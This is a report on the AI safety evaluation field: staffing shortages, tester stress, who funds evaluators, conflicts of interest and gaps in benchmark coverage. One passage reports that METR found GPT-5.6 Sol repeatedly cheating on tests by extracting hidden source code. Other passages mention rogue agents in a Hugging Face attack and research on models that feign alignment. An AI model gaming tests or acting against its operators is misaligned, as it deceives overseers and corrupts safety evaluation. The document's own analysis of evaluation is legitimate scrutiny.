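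Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team for METR around the same time. He turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026) ("Departing Google researcher's warning"). At METR, he plans to study why models become misaligned, whether existing safeguards are good enough and whether the industry can solve the problem. He believes AI could do "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026).

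Two recruits matter a lot to an organisation of 35 people. METR's staff list now also includes Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist when he helped investigate the Hugging Face attack in the summer. If he has left Redwood, an even more specialised group of outsiders has lost him to METR.

The resignation that attracted the most attention probably had little direct effect on evaluation, because the researcher who left had helped make models more capable rather than test them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he says he had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text.

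Bilal Chughtai resigned from Google DeepMind the same month, warning that AI was advancing faster than research on aligning it (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, which also reports Engels's departure). Chughtai's departure is closer to an outright loss for Google's safety work, though he may continue such work elsewhere.

Governments can also lose testers by giving them other jobs. This may happen when three senior CAISI officials make a planned move to the White House. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people making AI policy, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters. The three might keep directing tests after the move. But CAISI is small and had already lost its director, so it would be weakened if they worked on policy instead.

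All these people already worked in AI, so hiring them doesn't make the workforce larger. METR can't meet its needs for long by hiring from Anthropic and Google. The workforce grows through newcomers, who come from fellowships such as MATS, university courses and security firms, but it is unclear how many of them end up testing models.

### Stress

The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that several AISI employees had taken mental health leave or received professional counselling. ETNews' *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* (2026) ("Are we creating a monster?"), a South Korean account of the story, attributes the information to four people, who blamed the intense rounds of testing before each new model's release and the speed at which the technology was improving and spreading.

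Contract red teamers, by contrast, are distressed mainly by the material they have to write and read. AISI's testers may spend their days on ordinary-looking computer tasks and still fear, from the results, that the models are becoming dangerous. Shorter shifts and content warnings would do little to ease that fear, and extra staff would relieve only the workload.

Benton describes similar fears at Anthropic, where he says many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the risks of the systems they are building. Neither account includes a rate. Several people could be a small fraction of AISI's staff, but the absence of only one or two can badly affect a testing team.

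### What happens when releases double

For example, suppose an evaluator has 12 testers who each work 44 weeks a year, or 528 person-weeks in total. They spend a third of that time, 176 person-weeks, writing new tests, because models outgrow the old ones. (METR wrote in its August advertisement that its best-known measure was close to its limit.) That leaves 352 person-weeks for testing models. A full evaluation, including preparation and the final report, takes five people six weeks, or 30 person-weeks.

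If companies release ten models a year, the team needs 300 person-weeks to test them and has 52 left, enough for an eleventh model. If two testers were on leave all year, the team would have 264 person-weeks for testing and could finish eight full evaluations.

If releases doubled to 20 a year, fully evaluating all of them would take 600 person-weeks, more than the whole team works in a year.

| Response | Full evaluations | What the team gives up |
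|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 11 | Nine models go untested |
| Stop writing new tests | 17 | Three models go untested, and the tests become too easy |
| Shorten every evaluation | None | All 20 models get 17.6 person-weeks instead of 30 |
| Hire six more testers | 20 | Nothing, if the team can find them |

A team that shortens its evaluations can still report on every model, but some of the work takes about as long however rushed the team is. Suppose that setting up and running the tests takes 6 of the 30 person-weeks and writing the report takes 4. That leaves 20 for elicitation (drawing out a model's abilities), reading records of what the model did and following up odd results. With 17.6 person-weeks per model, only 7.6 are left for this work, a cut of 62%. Testers with less time for elicitation will find fewer dangerous abilities, so models may appear to become safer just because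 the testers are busier.

Annual totals also don't show when model releases fall close together. OpenAI and Anthropic released three models between them on September 22, 2026. Twelve testers working in groups of five can evaluate only two models at once, even if they have time to spare over the whole year.

The numbers in the preceding example are invented, but METR faces the same pressures. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November capability update, had eleven contributors, eight of whom are among the 25 technical staff on METR's website. A month earlier, METR had sent six employees to work inside Anthropic (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR acknowledged in its job advertisement that it does not yet run evaluations with the scale, reliability and speed that a formal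 role in regulation would require.

### What AI models can take over

AI models already do much of the repetitive work. OpenAI used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from those its red teamers wrote, and software can run a finished benchmark on dozens of models with little supervision.

Models also grade answers, but their accuracy depends on the subject and language. For example, the model that graded answers in the government institutes' ten-language exercise was much less reliable in Japanese than in some other languages. Finding the error rate for a new language requires people who speak it to check a sample of the grades.

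People also increasingly use AI models to read long records. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they still had to check its work.

Models have so far been much worse at inventing tests. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR researchers scored these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

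The way companies train models may explain this. Much of models' recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct solutions. This method works well when a computer can check the solution. No program can check whether an evaluation is useful, and people may not find out until they have run it on several models and someone has relied on the result.

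This finding may not hold for the stronger models that companies haven't released, because Kinniment and colleagues tested public ones. METR's staff also judged what would be useful to METR, which already has a large collection of tests. A university with no tests in its own language might get more from a model's mediocre first draft. Still, the models they tested failed at the part of evaluation that most needs scarce experts.

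Better models can even increase human work. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people, so somebody has to do the task or estimate the time. If three experts attempted each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours, they would need 6,000 hours, or about three and a half years of work for one person. The length of the tasks that models can complete has doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America, or every seven months over the past six years, according to 金融界. At those rates, tasks would have to become between three and eight times longer each year to remain difficult. METR's latest update relies on estimated times for its longest tasks, which saves labour but makes the results less certain.

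In the worked example, automation would let the team evaluate more models, but not all 20. If AI did all the setup and running, a full evaluation would take 24 person-weeks and the team could complete 14. If AI also saved four person-weeks of reading per evaluation, the team could complete 17. It would still have to leave out three models or hire more people.

### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

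Yoshua Bengio, whose deep learning research helped make today's models possible, thinks many of the people outside groups need should leave the frontier AI companies where they work. In an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He asked employees to consider whether they wanted to be part of it.

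He has a stake in the answer, since he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, but that it and similar groups lack time and people. This matches what Barnes says about METR, and both organisations can apparently find money more easily than staff.

Bengio concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, mainly that they have far more information and resources than the public. This is a serious argument against evaluators leaving, because company staff test models first, can see how they were trained, and advise the people who decide whether to release them. If everyone who worried about catastrophe left, those jobs would go to people who worried less. Benton says many safety researchers at the companies feel trapped, because they can either leave and be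 replaced by someone less conscientious or stay and risk taking part in enormous harm.

Seeing a danger up close is only useful if a person can act on it. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who thought everything might spiral out of control, but who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. People in that position may notice a danger and change very little. But employees can also speak out without leaving. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that after Coxon resigned, important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

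Outside evaluators sometimes have enough access to find serious problems. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and found that it repeatedly cheated on complex tests, including by extracting hidden source code to get the answers. METR reported this to OpenAI before the release, but the warning did not prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, in which some of the agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

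The six members of the METR team at Anthropic have company equipment, desks and internal tools, which gives these outsiders access closer to that of employees. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. People who have built or tested models at a company are likely to have that expertise, but they may also have friends there or own its shares. METR promises to disclose any conflicts of interest that it cannot remove.

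The case for leaving an AI company therefore depends on a person's job and where they would go next. A pretraining researcher who quits does not reduce the company's testing capacity. A safety researcher who moves to METR still does safety work and joins a team where one more person makes a noticeable difference, although their knowledge of the company's systems will slowly go out of date. If a good internal evaluator leaves the field, safety evaluation loses their skills. A mass departure would be riskier than a few moves, because METR could probably pay the newcomers but could not replace their access to the company's systems.

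Few people may answer Bengio's call. Anthropic's recent stock market listing, which Newsroom America calls a blockbuster, may give its employees another reason to stay. Some observers also suspect that people who joined the companies years ago to work on safety commitments and saw them achieve little are now very unlikely to leave. Painter thinks more company employees would join METR if governments set clear rules for independent evaluation, because the work would then have an established place in regulation.

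## Who pays for safety evaluation

AI companies pay for most of the testing that appears in their system cards. Foundations, rich individuals and governments pay for much of the rest. METR takes no money from AI companies, yet it can raise money faster than it can find staff. In the six months to August 2026, it secured commitments of about $71 million, roughly seven times the US centre's annual budget.

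### The funders behind system cards

The most direct evidence comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper that maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. Outsiders ran about 166, or just over two per card.

Multiple developers use the same outside evaluators, and some fund the evaluators they use. Funding for outside evaluation comes mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

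The comparison with chance is needed because random choices also produce uneven results. Suppose three funders are equally likely to pay for each of six evaluations. Each funder pays for exactly two evaluations in only 90 of the 3⁶ = 729 possible outcomes, or 12%. One funder pays for at least four evaluations 30% of the time, so a four-to-two split would not be good evidence of anything but chance. But one funder pays for all six only 0.4% of the time, so it would be reasonable to look for another cause if that happened.

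Concentration beyond chance could have a harmless cause, because funders don't choose at random. A foundation that cares about pandemics, for example, will keep paying for biology tests. The concentration shows that a few funders matter a great deal, but not that they have influenced any results.

The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of spending, so a benchmark that takes an afternoon counts as much as a month of work by virologists. The mapping also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Foundations often announce their grants, but developers usually pay fees under private contracts, so their payments are probably the most likely to be missing.

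### How much they spend

Public records don't show how much the big developers spend on evaluation. At the $1.2 million per employee reported for Anthropic, 50 full-time evaluators would cost $60 million a year. The headcount of 50 is only an illustration, because nobody outside the company knows whether it has 20 full-time evaluators or 200.

Fees for outside evaluators are just as obscure. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, but gives no amounts. Free use of models is a further subsidy whose value is seldom public. The $400,000 of credit that METR used in the Hugging Face investigation is an exception.

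Philanthropic grants are easier to find, although many pay for much more than evaluation. The research non-profit FAR.AI received over $30 million in commitments in 2025 for research and building the field, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR lists a wider range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but does not name Coefficient Giving.

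Some useful grants are small. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard where officials and researchers can read evaluation results. The 400-member coalition built a data standard for comparing these results across models and companies, and the US centre has adopted it.

Besides running their own institutes, governments give grants and buy services. The Alignment Project, a fund set up by AISI, has £27 million in total and has announced its first 60 grants. It funds research on making models do what people intend, so at most part of the money will go to evaluation. AISI is also one of METR's donors, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR is therefore financially independent of AI companies but not of governments that may use its findings.

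These amounts can't simply be added up, because some are commitments that may cover several years and others are one year's spending. Adding FAR.AI's total to Coefficient's would also count Coefficient's contribution to FAR.AI twice.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving is probably the most important philanthropic funder of AI safety research, though it has spent most of its money on global health and other causes unrelated to AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of the roughly $7 billion it has given away. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and under that name it appeared in the acknowledgements of far more conference papers on safety than any other philanthropic funder.

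Open Philanthropy's support for evaluation grew quickly in 2024. Its *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports spending roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for what language-model agents can do. The US and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to measure whether models could help with cyberattacks or pandemics. One foundation's choices had therefore affected tests used by both companies and governments.

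Open Philanthropy's own listing includes, for example, a grant of $1,052,500 to the Algorithmic Research Group for a language-model benchmark.

An analysis on the forum LessWrong counted $28 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2024 and classified 68% of it, about $19 million, as evaluation and benchmarking. The foundation's own figure for agent benchmarks alone is $6 million higher. The analysis may have missed grants that appeared late in the year, or classified some projects differently. Evaluation received well over half of the $28 million by either figure, but the 68% is too precise to rely on and covers only one year.

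Open Philanthropy warned that its grants database gives "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work, because the database generally leaves out money that the organisation directs on behalf of other donors. Those donors accounted for about 15% of the funds the organisation raised or directed in 2024. As more people give through Coefficient, outsiders will find it harder to trace money from the original donor to an evaluator.

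#### The grant to Redwood Research

In November 2025 Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36,566,000. Redwood later supplied one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and METR supplied the other two. Coefficient made the grant eight months before the attack, for research on controlling AI systems and on models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* therefore goes too far in calling it "the grant that bought the investigation". But the grant helped maintain an organisation with the right experts when OpenAI needed them.

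The grant is also very large for an organisation of Redwood's size. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article based on tax filings, reports that Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024. At that rate, the grant would last more than twelve years, so Redwood presumably plans to grow.

The same article cites a fall in Redwood's revenue, from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, as a sign of how fragile the funding is. The fall may be less alarming than it looks, because American charities often record a grant covering several years as revenue in the year it is promised, which can leave little to record in later years. Redwood also had savings, and it kept working as its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. Still, an organisation that depends on occasional very large grants has a strong reason to please the few donors who can make them.

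#### Alexander Berger's defence

In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends its role. He says that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He argues that governments move too slowly to build guardrails for AI in time, and that their safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He says of the companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." He also thinks regulators may eventually hire the experts philanthropy has trained.

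Berger makes a good case for having philanthropic money in the field. Coefficient funded AI safety for years when few others would, and the alternative for some of this work was probably no work at all. His argument is less persuasive as a defence of having so much of the money pass through one organisation, and Coefficient doesn't really claim otherwise. In October 2025 it published a post asking for more funders to correct its "blind spots", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient is Transformer's own main funder, as the article discloses.)

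### Conflicts of interest

Critics worry that the people who fund evaluators are too close to the companies being evaluated. Several ties are public. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of the company's safety policy. He is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders. Many people at Anthropic, at Coefficient and at the charities Coefficient supports have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money.

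Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He added that it had less of a personal stake than others in the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The personal ties show that the two organisations know each other well, but not that anyone at Anthropic has a say in Coefficient's grants.

The financial ties could soon become much stronger. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimated that the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is more than five times what Coefficient has ever given away. Coefficient invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to contribute to its funds, including one for AI safety. An Anthropic founder could therefore help pay for an evaluator of Anthropic without choosing it or even knowing about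 the grant.

Karnofsky has acknowledged the problem, writing that Anthropic's employees have many friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the charities that might review the company's claims. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. This would clearly exclude a charity that kept donated Anthropic shares, but it might not exclude one that received cash from the sale of those shares, even if that charity hoped for another donation the next year.

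#### Documented ties and inferred influence

A funder could influence evaluation mainly by pressing an evaluator to soften a result or by choosing to support evaluators whose views it already shares. The funding records described here contain no example of such pressure. Selective support would be hard to detect, because the funder doesn't have to give any orders and every evaluator can be honest.

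Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says that Coefficient doesn't fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. The lack of funding is consistent with her accusation, but Coefficient might just think her campaigns are ineffective. To tell the two apart, someone would need to compare Coefficient's decisions on many similar applicants, some of whom want to restrict Anthropic and some of whom don't. Grant databases aren't enough for this comparison because they list only successful applicants.

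Shared beliefs could narrow evaluation even when no money changes hands. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites research which finds that evaluators and company staff often move in the same social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways. The paper argues that evaluators should plan for bias, as forensic scientists have had to do, because well-intentioned experts can still overlook evidence that doesn't fit their expectations.

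Evidence from simulations is also too weak to settle how much commercial pressure matters. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) modelled what happens when evaluators have business reasons to favour developers. When the simulated participants followed simple rules, the market became somewhat more concentrated over 30 runs, but the change could easily be due to chance. When language models played the participants, concentration fell slightly, in only two runs.

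Fees create a more obvious incentive than shared beliefs. An evaluator with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one of them left after a bad report. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, which turned out to be far too generous.

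A company gains less from a favourable AI evaluation than from a favourable credit rating, because no investor has to see a particular evaluator's verdict before a model goes on sale. This weakens the evaluator's incentive to please its clients. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, whereas there were many banks, so an evaluator can't easily replace a client, and this strengthens the incentive.

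#### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have responded to these problems in very different ways.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Main safeguard | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free use of models | No donations from frontier companies' employees | Needs the companies' cooperation |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Pay never depends on the result | A client can go elsewhere |
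| Epoch AI | Payments for some of its work | Disclosure of sponsors | Owns AI and chip shares |

METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. In an older post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to such donations if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She listed these donations and free model access among METR's conflicting incentives. By March 2026, METR had told Transformer that it was much stricter in practice than its formal policy and had turned down some donations. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any gift made by frontier company employees or at their direction.

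This rule is costly because few people are both as rich and as worried about AI as Anthropic's early employees. With its $71 million, METR can probably afford the rule, but a small university group probably couldn't.

Apollo takes the opposite view, that evaluators should charge for their work as firms in established industries do. Apart from these fees, it refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules address bribes and shareholdings, but they can't do much about an evaluator's hope of being hired again.

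Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, charges its partners at least as much as industry consultants would. In *Support us*, Epoch promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, and discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies as part of a diversified portfolio. A pessimistic report from Epoch could in theory lower the value of these investments, though one report would have a tiny effect on the whole portfolio.

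Other organisations have published less. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policies from FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety or MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, on conflicts of interest arising from donations by frontier company employees. These organisations may have unpublished rules, but readers can't check them.

### Money that follows AI valuations

If much of the money for independent scrutiny comes from fortunes made in AI, that funding will rise and fall with the value of AI companies. TNW calls independent scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", comparing it to a financial contract whose value depends on something else.

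The argument rests on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. She put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion, assuming both companies went public. Giving away 10% of this each year would amount to $37 billion. If valuations halved, the same 10% would be $18.5 billion. If nervous donors also cut their giving to 5% a year, it would fall to about $9 billion, a quarter of the original amount. Ransohoff thinks annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors gave faster.

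TNW warns that a crash would shrink the budget for auditing AI just as the case for auditing it became stronger. A smaller budget is plausible, but whether the case would become stronger depends on how companies respond to the crash. They might release fewer models, which would leave less to test. Or they might cut their own safety teams and rush out products to raise money, which would make outside testing more important.

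Several things would limit the effect of a fall in share prices on evaluators. Most evaluators need very little compared with $37 billion, so donors could choose to protect them even in a bad year. Multi-year grants keep paying after share prices fall if the donor has already set the money aside. METR's donors include old foundations whose wealth isn't tied to AI in particular, and its ban on employee donations excludes the most direct form of AI money. But the ban may not cover a grant from a pooled fund with donors who got rich from AI.

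Internal testing, which makes up 68% of the evaluations in system cards, also depends on the companies' finances. A crash could therefore reduce both first-party and third-party evaluation, even if philanthropists gave all the money they had pledged. Government institutes would be the least exposed, although their budgets depend on tax revenue and politicians' priorities.

The same concern applies to other causes. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* argues that Coefficient and GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, now depend on the same volatile source of money. A funding boom may also make the field of safety evaluation less varied. If billions of dollars arrive from people who share Anthropic's outlook, evaluators with that outlook will grow fastest.

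### Ways to separate payment from control

The simplest way to make evaluators independent would be to stop companies from choosing them, even if companies still paid them. Proposals for doing this differ mainly in who collects the money and whether companies can refuse to contribute.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Reluctant companies can stay out |
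| Compulsory fee | Companies, by law | A separate fund administrator | Needs new legislation |
| Public laboratory | Taxpayers | The laboratory does the work itself | Depends on government support |
| Disclosure | Whoever pays now | Usually the developer | Leaves the incentives alone |

#### Pooled funds and levies

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that joined, and assign an auditor to each job. Companies couldn't choose their auditors, so an auditor who wrote a harsh report would still get work. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, prefer this to testing by a federal agency partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have made agencies less independent of politics. It isn't obvious why a clearinghouse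 under direct government oversight would be more independent.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* similarly proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. It describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support the number of assessments that governments and the public want.

An opt-in fund works only as long as companies want to belong to it. A company that can leave when it dislikes its auditor's report keeps some of the power that the fund was supposed to remove. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in the trust that pays for Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put in at the start, and the board members' contracts are with the trust, but the board still needs Meta to keep adding money.

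Kalkar and colleagues therefore favour compulsory fees. Under their proposal, an administrator that neither AI companies nor evaluators could control would collect the fees, choose a qualified evaluator and pay it. Fees would depend partly on how complicated the work was. American law already requires public companies to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and the agency still decides whether a drug may be sold.

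The fund would have five separate budgets, covering ordinary evaluations; repeat tests and incident investigations; grants for new methods and new evaluators; public reporting; and the fund's own administration. Neither companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test. Companies would pay in advance and the fund would keep a reserve, so a fall in AI share prices would take longer to affect evaluators' funding than it would if they relied on donations.

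Kalkar and colleagues want to forbid evaluators from selling a company advice on how to fix the problems they find, since the advice could be worth more than the evaluation. They would also exclude anyone who owns shares in the company, or whose close relatives do. The field is small and many experts have worked for the companies, so the second rule could exclude many qualified people. Some of the paper's authors work for the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation and Humane Intelligence, so their employers might benefit from such a fund.

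Existing laws do much less. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets evaluators apply for official recognition but doesn't require any company to hire one. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028, by auditors who are financially independent of frontier companies. An auditor can meet this requirement by owning no shares in the company that hires it and doing no other business with it, but the company still pays for the audit, which may give the auditor a reason to please it.

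#### Public money and disclosure

Taxpayers could pay for more of the work directly. A draft federal bill would give the US centre $100 million a year, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The centre would also license private auditors, and frontier companies would have to hire them. Licensing would screen out incompetent auditors, but companies could still shop around among the licensed ones.

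The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory that could recruit from the same pool as industry. This might solve the US centre's pay problem, but it would not protect the laboratory from an administration that preferred not to publish the laboratory's findings.

Funding can also combine public and private money. The US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. Separate committees, both independent of the sponsors, oversee and review the research. Kalkar and colleagues suggest this arrangement as a model for limited public contributions to AI evaluation.

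Disclosure would be the quickest remedy because it needs no new institution. For each outside evaluation, a developer could state in its system card who paid, how much, and whether the evaluator received free credit or held shares. Philanthropic funders could also list the grants they make with other donors' money, which Coefficient's database generally leaves out. Disclosure would not remove an evaluator's reasons to please its funder, but readers could give less weight to results where those reasons were strong.

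## How the division of labour affects which risks are measured

The people who pay for, write and run safety tests cover some risks much better than others. Who they are and whom they work for may explain this, but that is harder to show, because any group of evaluators might neglect a risk that is very difficult to measure.

### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of developers with outsiders. They collected what developers published with 186 model releases, plus 248 later sources such as research papers and public rankings, and scored how much detail each gave on seven kinds of social impact. For example, a developer gets 0 for not mentioning bias, 1 for saying it checks for bias, 2 for giving a benchmark score, and 3 for also explaining the test well enough for a reader to understand or repeat it.

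In the version published in 2026, first-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64, almost the same as in the 2025 version (0.72 and 2.62). The share of first-party reports that mentioned the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content changed more, falling from 12% to 8% (15 of 186). The 2026 abstract describes all 248 later sources as third-party, but the full text counts only 211 as entirely third-party. Another 17 came from developers writing about their own models, and 20 were mixed.

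The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 comes partly from how the sources were sampled. Each release got a score in all seven categories, with a 0 wherever the developer wrote nothing. An outside study entered the sample only if it covered at least one category, and papers also had to be peer reviewed. A developer with perfect scores in two categories and nothing in the other five would average 0.86, while an outsider with a perfect score in the only category it covered would get 3.

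The quarterly scores for release reports average about 0.56 overall, so the 0.77 presumably also includes 191 scores for evaluations that developers published after release. If so, those later evaluations averaged about 2.2, much closer to the outsiders' 2.64. When developers publish an evaluation separately, they apparently describe it almost as well as outsiders do. The bigger problem is that they usually publish nothing at release, when customers are choosing a model. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model.

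Two people scoring independently gave the same score 85% of the time, so the scoring was fairly reliable. But the scores measure detail, not quality, so a clear description of a bad test can earn a 3. Reuel and colleagues also left out reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because those concern other risks, such as biological weapons. Their study therefore cannot show whether social impacts get less attention than dangerous capabilities.

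The table shows how release reports changed over time. Each yearly figure is the average of the study's quarterly figures for that year, weighted by the number of releases.

| Year | Releases | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
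| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Environmental reporting fell sharply. Reporting on bias fell less, and its average rose to 1.09 in the last quarter of the data, the highest since early 2023, though that quarter had only 11 releases. These averages can fall just because less forthcoming developers join the sample, but some companies clearly began to report less themselves. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two Llama models but made only vague remarks about bias for its most recent one. Reporting by Google and Anthropic declined in a similar way.

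### What the tests cover

Google DeepMind's own researchers described some of these gaps early on. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations and found few tests for images, audio or video, none for several ethical and social risks, and little attention to how people use a model. In a 2023 Google DeepMind chart, 85.6% of evaluations examined what a model could do, 9.1% its interactions with people, and 5.3% its wider effects on society. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) adds that even where evaluations of a risk existed, they did not cover it comprehensively.

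A newer review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, classifies 210 safety benchmarks by how much they could discover.

| What the benchmark looks for | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Harms defined in advance, usually with fixed prompts | 170 |
| New examples of familiar harms | 33 |
| Problems well known in other research but rarely treated as safety issues | 5 |
| Behaviour that nobody has foreseen | 2 |

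The third row includes failures on data unlike anything in a model's training. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 test only a single exchange, so they can't detect manipulation that builds up over a long conversation. 166 rely mainly on a pass rate, which doesn't measure how severe the failures are. A model that fails 10 prompts in 1,000 by telling crude jokes gets the same 99% pass rate as one that fails 10 by giving usable instructions for poisoning someone. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

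The review also describes AIR 2024, a benchmark whose categories come from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. The AIR 2024 paper compared three earlier benchmarks with this list, and the most comprehensive covered 71% of the most specific categories. The main omissions included automated decision-making and discrimination against legally protected groups.

These reviews show that the gaps are real but contain little about what causes them. Five features of the division of labour could each contribute to these gaps.

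### Access to models and company information

Outside evaluators can only measure what they have access to. Reuel and colleagues' counts of third-party evaluations provide a rough check of how much this matters, because some developers release their models' parameters and others don't.

| Developer | Open or closed models | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
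| Anthropic | All closed | 101 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Some of each | 127 | 27 | 18 | 0 |
| Alibaba | All open | 134 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | All open | 43 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| EleutherAI | All open | 18 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

Outsiders tested Anthropic's closed models for offensive content and bias many times but produced no environmental evaluations. EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes its models, has far fewer outside evaluations than Anthropic, but a fifth of them concern the environment. A researcher can run an open model on a computer with a power meter, but not one that runs only in its developer's data centres. One of the study's interviewees complained that some computing providers "will not tell you the zip code of their data center", though environmental impact depends partly on location.

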